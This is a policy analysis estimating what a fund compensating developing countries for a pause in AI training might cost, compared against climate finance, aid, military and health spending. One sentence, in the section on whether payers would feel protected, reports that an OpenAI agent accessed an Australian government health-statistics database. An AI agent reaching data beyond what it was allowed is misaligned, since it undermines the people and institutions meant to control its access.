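The losses also build up, which is easy to miss. If AI would have added 1 percent to an economy every year, a country without it is 1 percent poorer after one year and about 5 percent poorer after five. Ignoring compounding and ordinary growth:

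lost income in a given year = yearly output × AI's yearly growth effect × years since the pause began × share of the effect lost

The calculation below uses the fifth year. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might cut the risk substantially but might not be enough, and more than two dozen researchers have proposed a pause of about ten years. For developing countries other than China, on the high estimate, the first year's loss is 1.3 percent of $22 trillion, or $286 billion. By the fifth year it is $1.43 trillion.

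### Keeping the models that already exist

That figure assumes that the pause removes everything AI would have added, but halting training would not do that. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, two of the researchers behind the ten-year proposal, told the magazine Nautilus that chip makers would switch from chips that can train new models to "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are useless in practice for training. People could go on using today's AI, and could probably use more of it each year.

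So the bill depends on how much of AI's future contribution needs better models and how much needs only wider use of current ones. Early in a pause, wider use probably accounts for much more of it, because most firms are still learning to use the models they have. Better models would matter more later. The table therefore shows the fifth-year bill under three assumptions about this split, each with the low and the high growth estimate.

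| Recipients | Whole effect lost | Half lost | A tenth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income countries | $2 billion to $39 billion | $1 billion to $19.5 billion | $0.2 billion to $4 billion |
| Developing countries except China | $77 billion to $1,430 billion | $39 billion to $715 billion | $8 billion to $143 billion |
| The same, plus four chip-making economies | $105 billion to $1,950 billion | $53 billion to $975 billion | $11 billion to $195 billion |

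Even the low ends are arguably too high. Acemoglu based his estimate largely on studies of tools that people were already using, so a pause would remove very little of the gain he predicts. A government that accepted his estimate would have almost no claim for lost growth, so one that wanted compensation would cite a different estimate.

The size of the fund depends as much on which countries receive money as on which economist's estimate is used. On the high estimate, and assuming half the effect is lost, a fund for low-income countries alone would need $19.5 billion in the fifth year. A fund for every developing country except China would need 37 times as much.

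Two other choices would make the fund smaller. It could cover only the tax that a government would have collected on the lost income. If tax is 15 percent of output, $715 billion falls to about $107 billion, though citizens would bear the rest of the loss. The fund could also pay partly in kind. Dennis and colleagues list access to AI systems, alongside money and computing resources, as a way to share AI's benefits. Subsidised use of existing models would cost donors less than cash, but it would do little for places with poor internet access.

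The method probably leaves out the main loss for chip-making economies. A growth rate measures what AI adds to its users' output, and even the high estimate puts Taiwan's first-year loss at only about $10 billion. The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC had sales of more than $100 billion in 2025, so losing a fifth of them would cost twice as much. Switching plants to inference-only chips would limit the damage, but it is unclear how much of the lost business those chips would replace, since demand for new chips comes partly from the race to train AI models.

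### Beside climate finance, aid and company spending

An AI pause fund can be compared with three yearly sums. Climate finance was $136.7 billion in 2024. Aid was $174.3 billion in 2025, and the OECD expects a further fall of 6.9 percent in 2026, which would bring it to about $162 billion, but News.at gives $174.3 billion as the 2026 forecast. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, much of it on data centres.

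The next table takes the middle assumption, with half the effect lost, and shows the fifth-year bill as a percentage of each sum.

| Recipients | Climate finance, 2024 | Aid, 2026 forecast | Four companies' capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income countries | 1 to 14 percent | 1 to 12 percent | under 3 percent |
| Developing countries except China | 28 to 523 percent | 24 to 441 percent | 5 to 99 percent |
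| The same, plus four chip-making economies | 38 to 713 percent | 32 to 601 percent | 7 to 134 percent |

Rich states could afford a fund for low-income countries without doing anything unusual by the standards of climate finance. It would still be a big change for the recipients, who got $9.6 billion in climate finance in 2024, about half the high estimate for the fund.

For the middle group, even the low estimate of $39 billion exceeds all climate grants in 2024. The high estimate is more than five times total climate finance, including loans and private investment. Donors took 13 years after the Copenhagen promise to reach $100 billion a year, and no plausible increase in aid budgets would cover the high estimate.

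Company spending shows that the money exists, but governments do not control it. Dennis and colleagues mention a share of AI companies' profits, or of tax revenue, as a possible source. A levy of 5 percent on the $725 billion would raise about $36 billion, close to the low estimate for developing countries. But a pause would probably cut this spending, so the levy would raise less in the years when the claims were growing. Congress would also have to approve an American levy and then agree to send the money abroad.

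### How much of each $100 promised came as grants

Rich countries had promised $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020. Public climate finance that year came to $68.1 billion, according to the OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2016‑2020*. Of this, $48.6 billion was loans, $17.9 billion was grants and $1.6 billion was equity (shares in companies and projects). Donors therefore gave $17.90 in grants for every $100 they had promised.

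The promise was still $100 billion in 2024, when grants reached $29.7 billion. By then each $100 promised brought $29.70.

| Billions of dollars | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Promised | 100 | 100 |
| Provided and mobilised | 83.3 | 136.7 |
| Loans | 48.6 | 68.5 |
| Grants | 17.9 | 29.7 |
| Grants per $100 promised | $17.90 | $29.70 |
| Grants per $100 provided and mobilised | $21.50 | $21.70 |

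Grants made up about 22 percent of what donors counted as climate finance in both years (last row). Recipients got more grants because the total grew.

The $29.70 figure for 2024 may also be a high point. Argus Media reports that grants were 24 percent of public finance in 2023, which works out at about $25 per $100 promised. In 2020 dollars, the 2024 figure is worth about $24.50. The OECD projects that aid, which pays for many of these grants, will be about 31 percent below its 2024 level by 2028. If climate grants fell by the same proportion, they would be back to roughly $20 per $100.

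These figures also don't show how much money recipients received. Rivera and colleagues could trace payments equal to about 59 percent of the public finance reported for 2024. If the same share applies to grants, about $17.60 of the $29.70 had a matching payment that year. This adjustment is rough because their count is a minimum.

The discount measures how much of a large headline sum recipients keep rather than repay. Neither figure is a default rate, because donors never promised $100 billion in grants.

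The next table applies the two rates to a pause fund. It assumes that donors announce a sum equal to the fifth-year bill, with half the effect lost, and fund it with the same mix of money as climate finance. Donors may not do this.

| Recipients | Headline sum | Grants at the 2020 rate | Grants at the 2024 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income countries | $1 billion to $19.5 billion | $0.2 billion to $3.5 billion | $0.3 billion to $5.8 billion |
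| Developing countries except China | $39 billion to $715 billion | $7 billion to $128 billion | $11 billion to $212 billion |
| The same, plus four chip-making economies | $53 billion to $975 billion | $9 billion to $175 billion | $16 billion to $290 billion |

Donors would have to announce $559 at the 2020 rate, or $337 at the 2024 rate, for every $100 of compensation they meant to deliver. To deliver the low estimate of $39 billion to developing countries other than China, they would have to announce between $130 billion and $215 billion, or about 1 to 1.5 times total climate finance in 2024.

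The poorest countries get most of their public climate finance as grants, so a fund limited to them could expect a larger share of grants than the average suggests. That advantage may be shrinking. According to the OECD, grants made up 62 percent of public climate finance for the least developed countries between 2016 and 2020, but the campaign network Eurodad says in *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans* that more than half of their climate finance is now loan-based. The two figures may not count exactly the same money, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

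### Why loans do not replace lost income

Counting the grant portion of each loan improves the result somewhat. The Green Climate Fund calculates this portion for the loans it receives from donors. France's $381 million loan in the first funding round was equivalent to a grant of $105 million, or 28 percent of the loan, and the grant portion of Canada's loans in the three rounds was between 15 and 20 percent. If a quarter of every climate loan counted as a grant, each $100 promised would have produced about $30 in grants in 2020 and $47 in 2024.

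A quarter is probably too high. The OECD classed only 23 percent of the development banks' climate loans between 2016 and 2020 as concessional, and Eurodad gives a similar share for multilateral loans in the latest data. The banks' other loans can still be cheaper than market loans because the banks borrow cheaply, but the subsidy in them is smaller.

The borrower has to repay the rest of a loan, and a country that has given up growth, like one that has closed a chip plant, has no new business to earn the money. The gap in its income would also widen every year. On the high growth estimate, with half the effect lost, a country with a yearly output of $100 billion would have $0.65 billion less income in the first year and $6.5 billion less in the tenth. If it borrowed each year to cover the gap, it would owe almost $36 billion after ten years, before interest. That is more than a third of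 its original output, and the borrowing would not have made its economy any larger.

Cheap loans with a long grace period might be good enough for a short pause with a known end, and they would cost donors much less than grants. If AI delivered all the delayed growth once the pause ended, the borrowing country would have lost time, but it could repay the loan from its later income.

But the pauses under discussion have no known end. Scher and colleagues expect that the pause they propose could last decades, and the growth that would repay the debt might never come if researchers failed to find a safe way to build more capable systems. The lender could take on that risk by cancelling the debt if training never resumed. The loan would then become a grant, and the lender would have to budget for it as one.

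## Whether climate finance is a fair guide to an AI pause fund

An estimate based on climate grants assumes that rich states would treat an AI pause much as they have treated climate change. Two speakers at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 thought the two issues were alike, but for opposite reasons. Secretary-General António Guterres called them "chapters of the same story" about who has power. President Trump said that the people now warning that AI will kill everyone had made the same kind of prediction about global warming. He has also dismissed AI risks as a "hoax", according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026).

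While Trump's view prevails in Washington, climate finance probably overstates what rich states would pay for an AI pause, since his administration has cancelled its pledges to the Green Climate Fund and would be unlikely to make new ones for AI. But a pause fund would have to outlast several governments, and the climate record supports more than one forecast over that period. It could show roughly the most that rich states will pay, or how contributions build up to large sums once governments agree on a figure. It could also be the wrong record to use, because governments might pay for an AI pause as they pay for defence.

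### The case that donors are near their limit

Climate finance had advantages that an AI pause fund would lack. A treaty obliges richer countries to help pay, and scientists have agreed for decades on what causes climate change. The countries asked to pay emitted much of the greenhouse gas, and they are reminded of it at a yearly conference. Even so, they reached the $100 billion goal two years late and provided about two thirds of the public money as loans. They gave least to the loss and damage fund, which came closest to compensation. It held $474 million in July 2026, less than 0.4 percent of one year's climate finance.

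An AI pause fund would start with no treaty obliging states to pay and no agreement on who is to blame, and researchers still disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. All of its money would be compensation. Donors are also trying to cut spending. Britain said in July 2026 that it would switch some climate finance from grants to loans and use the savings to help pay for a cap on domestic bus fares. On this view, the roughly $30 billion that donors gave in climate grants in 2024 is close to the most they will give, and an AI pause fund would raise less.

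Hoekstra, the EU's climate commissioner, came close to this view of climate money when he ruled out new EU promises before COP31. Applying it to an AI pause is an inference from the figures. Dennis and colleagues think sharing AI's benefits with other countries could prove intractable, partly because governments may be reluctant to divert resources to it.

The record does not show that donors paid as much as they were willing to, though. A government that has met its target has little reason to reveal how much more it would pay, and donors together exceeded their shared target by 37 percent in 2024. Apart from the United States, the Green Climate Fund's largest donors paid almost everything they pledged in its first two rounds. Payments to the fund were low mostly because pledges were low, and governments might pledge more for a cause that worried them more.

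This reply is more convincing about the amount of money than about its form. The climate finance total grew by 64 percent between 2020 and 2024, but grants stayed at about 22 percent of it. Outside the ozone fund, donors have mostly avoided paying anyone for lost income.

### The case that an agreed number brings in money

Climate finance more than doubled between 2016 and 2024, despite a pandemic, a war in Europe and four years of an American president who opposed it. Donors had a numerical target, and the OECD tracked their progress. The money also came through so many channels that no single failure stopped it. Development banks and private investors more than made up for the fall in governments' direct finance in 2024, and South Africa's coal deal lost only about 7 percent of its pledges when the United States left.

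The donors that asked COP31 to recognise the $100 billion goal as met hold a version of this view, at least about climate. Applying it to a pause fund is again an inference, but UN officials seem to have drawn a similar lesson for AI. They have proposed a Global Fund for AI to help developing countries get basic skills, data and computing power. In July 2025 Guterres sent the General Assembly a report on how to finance it, which Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* (2025) summarises.

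Under that plan, governments and philanthropists would provide the core money. Large technology platforms could add 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions, and digital asset exchanges could contribute some of the assets they trade. Development banks could finance projects jointly with the fund. The report also suggests forgiving a country's debts if it commits to building AI capacity, and selling bonds that donors would later repay from their pledges.

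The bonds are the most interesting idea for an AI pause because they would raise cash at the start and spread the cost to donors over many years. But investors would buy them only if they believed the donors would pay. A donor that can cancel its pledge after an election would have to offer a legal guarantee, and few governments have wanted to give one for climate money.

Most of the growth in climate finance also came as bank loans and private investment, which are poorly suited to compensation. Grants are a better comparison, and they grew by about $3 billion a year between 2020 and 2024. If a pause fund grew at the same pace from zero, it would take about 13 years to reach $39 billion a year, the low estimate of what developing countries other than China would lose in the fifth year. A fund for low-income countries alone would take six or seven years to reach $19.5 billion a year, the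 high estimate for those countries.

Slow growth did limited damage to climate finance, because solar farms that start late still produce power. A country that stops training AI models, however, loses income from the first year. An agreed funding target with yearly reporting would probably help a pause fund grow, but the fund would need much of its money before it had time to grow.

### What states pay for security

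The world spent $2,887 billion on its armed forces in 2025, or 2.5 percent of its economic output, according to *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026) by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Spending rose for the eleventh year in a row.

| Yearly sum | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| World military spending, 2025 | 2,887 |
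| United States military spending, 2025 | 954 |
| European NATO members' military spending, 2025 | 559 |
| Climate finance from developed countries, 2024 | 136.7 |
| US military aid approved for Ukraine, yearly average 2022 to 2024 | 42 |
| Climate grants, 2024 | 29.7 |

The United States, the European members of NATO and Japan, a group that includes most of the large climate donors, together spent about $1,575 billion on their militaries. Climate grants come to less than 2 percent of that. Germany's military spending grew by 24 percent, or about $22 billion, in 2025, while its climate spending from the budget fell by €1.4 billion.

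At COP31, Hilda Heine, the president of the Marshall Islands, complained that spending on war was growing while "the greatest security threat we face remains underfunded". She was talking about climate change, but her argument implies that governments find money for what they regard as security, so an AI pause could draw on much larger budgets if they saw it as security too. Dennis and colleagues come closer to making this argument about AI. They list security among the reasons leading AI states might share AI's benefits. Sharing could persuade other countries to accept safety standards and calm a race between states by making it less harmful to lose.

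Total military spending is a poor benchmark for a fund, however, because most of it pays soldiers and manufacturers at home. Aid to Ukraine is a better one because it supports another country that bears heavy costs, and the donors believe that their own safety is at stake. The United States approved $127 billion in military aid for Ukraine between 2022 and 2024, more than 60 times what it has paid into the Green Climate Fund since 2014. Aid at that rate, $42 billion a year, would cover the low estimate of the fifth-year bill for developing countries other than China, but not the high estimate of $715 billion.

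The United States approved no new military aid for Ukraine in 2025 because of a change of president, which had also ended American payments to the Green Climate Fund. SIPRI's researchers expect Ukraine's spending to keep growing partly because of a large loan from the European Union, so support for an ally at war, like climate finance, can come as debt.

States have also been late to keep military promises. In 2014 NATO members pledged to move towards spending 2 percent of their output on defence within ten years. By SIPRI's measure, which differs from NATO's own, seven of the 29 European members were still below 2 percent in 2025, and Germany had only just passed it for the first time since 1990. European spending rose quickly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and under American pressure. In June 2025 NATO members set a target of 5 percent of output by 2035 (SIPRI, *Military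 expenditure*, 2026).

It is easier to see who has fallen short of NATO's 5 percent target than of the $300 billion climate goal, which is due in the same year, because each NATO member owes a share of its own output. But one SIPRI researcher warns that governments trying to reach the target may blur the line between military spending and other spending that they call security. Climate donors have similarly blurred the line between climate finance and other spending on roads and drains.

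Security budgets therefore show that rich states can pay far more than they have for climate, and can pay it quickly when they are frightened, but not that the money would be more reliable. Military budgets also compete with a pause fund for tax revenue. Tian and Liang (2025), in *Rebalancing Military Spending Towards Achieving Sustainable Development*, warn that military spending can divert money from social programmes. And a government that saw a foreign training run as a threat might prefer to spend its defence budget on preventing the run by force or sanctions rather than on compensation.

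Fear and generosity also overlap in health emergencies. By September 2026 the United States had committed $887 million to fighting an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, according to The Standard's *HIV funding squeeze deepens as US commits $887m to DRC Ebola response* (2026). This is more than all donors together have pledged to the loss and damage fund, even though the administration has cut foreign aid drastically. Ebola can cross borders, so self-protection was probably one motive, though the money is also humanitarian.

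International money for HIV, a slower and more familiar disease than Ebola, fell by 18 percent in 2025. An AI pause might attract money at first, as Ebola did, but then need donors to keep paying every year with no new emergency to prompt them, as HIV programmes do. The HIV record is better than 2025 alone implies, since the fall was the largest in almost two decades and Congress still provided $4.6 billion for direct HIV support in 2026.

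### Whether payers would feel protected

Paying for a pause would count as security spending only if the payers thought it would make them safer. Some evidence from September 2026 suggests that they might. On 23 September, France convened a UN Security Council meeting on the risks of the most advanced AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including the possible loss of human control. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an AI agent built by OpenAI had accessed a government database of health statistics.

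Finland and Norway also launched a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Its supporters want governments to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain capability levels. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) lists endorsements from the president of the European Commission and from leaders or senior officials of Germany, Canada, Australia, Denmark, the Netherlands, Spain and other countries. Several of these countries are reliable climate donors, but the article mentions no money and does not name the United States or China among the endorsers.

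The heads of AI companies went further than most governments. In an essay published on 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported. Ten days later, Guterres asked governments for something similar, the "responsible pacing of AI", in his last General Assembly address, according to Cyprus Mail's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026).

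These calls deserve some weight, because the people making them know the technology and would lose sales if it slowed down. They may also benefit, since an industry-wide slowdown would hold back their rivals. But pacing is much milder than a pause, and none of Amodei's three steps, as ANI describes them, involves paying other countries. Company heads also have no say over public budgets.

Trump does have a say, and CBS News reported in September that he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A fund that collected money from governments and paid it out under an AI treaty would be global governance by almost any definition.

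Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the incident channel with China would cover AI incidents with national security implications, which suggests that American officials can see AI as a danger and still reject limits on building it. The calls to slow down could matter more under a later president, or after an accident that frightened voters. For now the president's refusal outweighs them, because no large fund is plausible without American money.

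### Few payers and a deal that can break at once

Even if rich states saw a pause as self-protection, a pause fund would differ from climate finance in ways that could make them more or less likely to pay.

Payment would have to begin when the pause did, or earlier if governments wanted the money before they closed their chip plants. Few climate donors have paid that early. They had eleven years to meet the pledge they made at Copenhagen, while chip makers would start losing orders in the first months of a pause.

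Dozens of donors share the joint climate goal, so any one of them could pay less without attracting much attention. An AI pause might depend on the United States, China and perhaps ten others. Each would have a strong reason to pay, because the others would notice if it didn't and the agreement could collapse. In this respect a pause fund would be more like the ozone fund than the $100 billion climate goal. But with so few payers, nobody could fill a large gap. Climate finance is a particularly poor guide to China, which has insisted on its status as a developing country in climate talks but would be one of the two leading powers in the pause that Scher and colleagues propose.

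When climate finance arrives late, the recipient's plans suffer and the world gets slightly warmer. If a country in an AI pause went unpaid, it could resume training. That threat could keep payments on time, which nothing in the climate texts does, but recipients could also use the threat to demand more money.

But only a country that could train advanced models has this power. Taiwan and South Korea make the chips or the memory, and some Gulf states could buy large numbers of chips, so donors would have strong reasons to keep paying them. Malawi could not credibly threaten to build a frontier model. A fund driven by security would pay the countries that could break the pause and might neglect those that had only hoped to benefit from better AI. Low-income countries also received a small share of climate finance, 7 percent in 2023 and 2024, though for different reasons.

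A lower threshold for the pause would give more countries this leverage. Many middle-income governments could probably assemble enough chips to exceed the low limit that Scher and colleagues propose if nobody stopped them, so they would have a reason to ask for payment and donors would have a reason to pay them.

### What poorer countries have been offered for AI so far

Governments have already had a chance, with the Global Fund for AI, to show whether they will give poorer countries money for AI. The fund would pay for building AI capacity, which is almost the opposite of paying countries to pause AI development, but it would ask the same donors for money.

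Its target is small. The 2025 report suggested starting with $1 billion to $3 billion, which would help a group of countries with almost no AI capacity reach a basic level over two to four years. In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres settled on $3 billion, which he described in remarks published by the United Nations as less than one percent of a single technology company's yearly revenue. Donors pledged more than three times as much to the Green Climate Fund's 2020–2023 round.

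Five months later, Guterres opened the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. He said private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in 2025, and public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error" by comparison. According to the UN's *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he promised to send the General Assembly his recommendations for the fund shortly. More than 20 countries had nominated centres for a new network to share AI training and expertise. Governments joined the network fairly readily, perhaps because nominating an existing centre costs little.

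Reporters asked the president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, when the fund would open and how large it would be. She said it would not exist before September but would be set up by the next Dialogue in 2027, and that she could not "speak about numbers". She added that "money is hardly the challenge" in a world with billions and trillions, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Recipients of climate finance might disagree, because for years they have seen donors that had the money fail to send it.

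Developing countries were still asking for the fund to be set up. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, a think tank that developing countries set up, requested "the establishment of the proposed Global Fund on AI". After the dialogue, the co-chairs called sustained investment essential, but the account of their summary in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* mentions no fund or amount. By mid-September the fund was still a proposal that Guterres "has called for", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026). No government appears to have pledged money to it by then.

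Private donors have not filled the gap either. Less than 1 percent of AI investment goes to social impact, according to a white paper described in Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* (2026). The United Arab Emirates, among the first donors to the loss and damage fund, has an AI initiative for Africa and could also be an early donor to an AI pause fund.

Spending on AI skills abroad is weak evidence about whether donors would pay into a pause fund they regarded as self-protection, because teaching those skills does not make a donor much safer. It is better evidence about donors' generosity, and on that point it agrees with the climate record. Attention to AI has grown much faster than funding. At the UN General Assembly, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI in 2026, up from five in 2022.

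The hopes the UN has encouraged could also raise the price of a pause. Guterres told the Dialogue that AI could "compress decades of development into years". The International Monetary Fund estimated in July that, under the right conditions, AI could add about 4 percent to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade, or roughly 0.4 percent a year. That falls between the low and high growth figures used to estimate the size of a pause fund. Governments that have asked donors to help them build AI would not easily accept a smaller payment for giving up some of it.

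Some researchers would combine the two requests. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) proposes sharing AI's economic gains and technology together with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Under a pause, donors could pay partly in kind through a fund like the one Guterres wants, giving poorer countries the skills and computing power to use existing models. Donors would be buying cooperation as well as giving aid, which might appeal to finance ministers who dislike giving aid alone.

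The loss and damage fund took 37 months from its creation to its first call for requests. The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). If governments created the AI fund at that meeting and moved at the same pace, poorer countries could first apply for money in June 2030.
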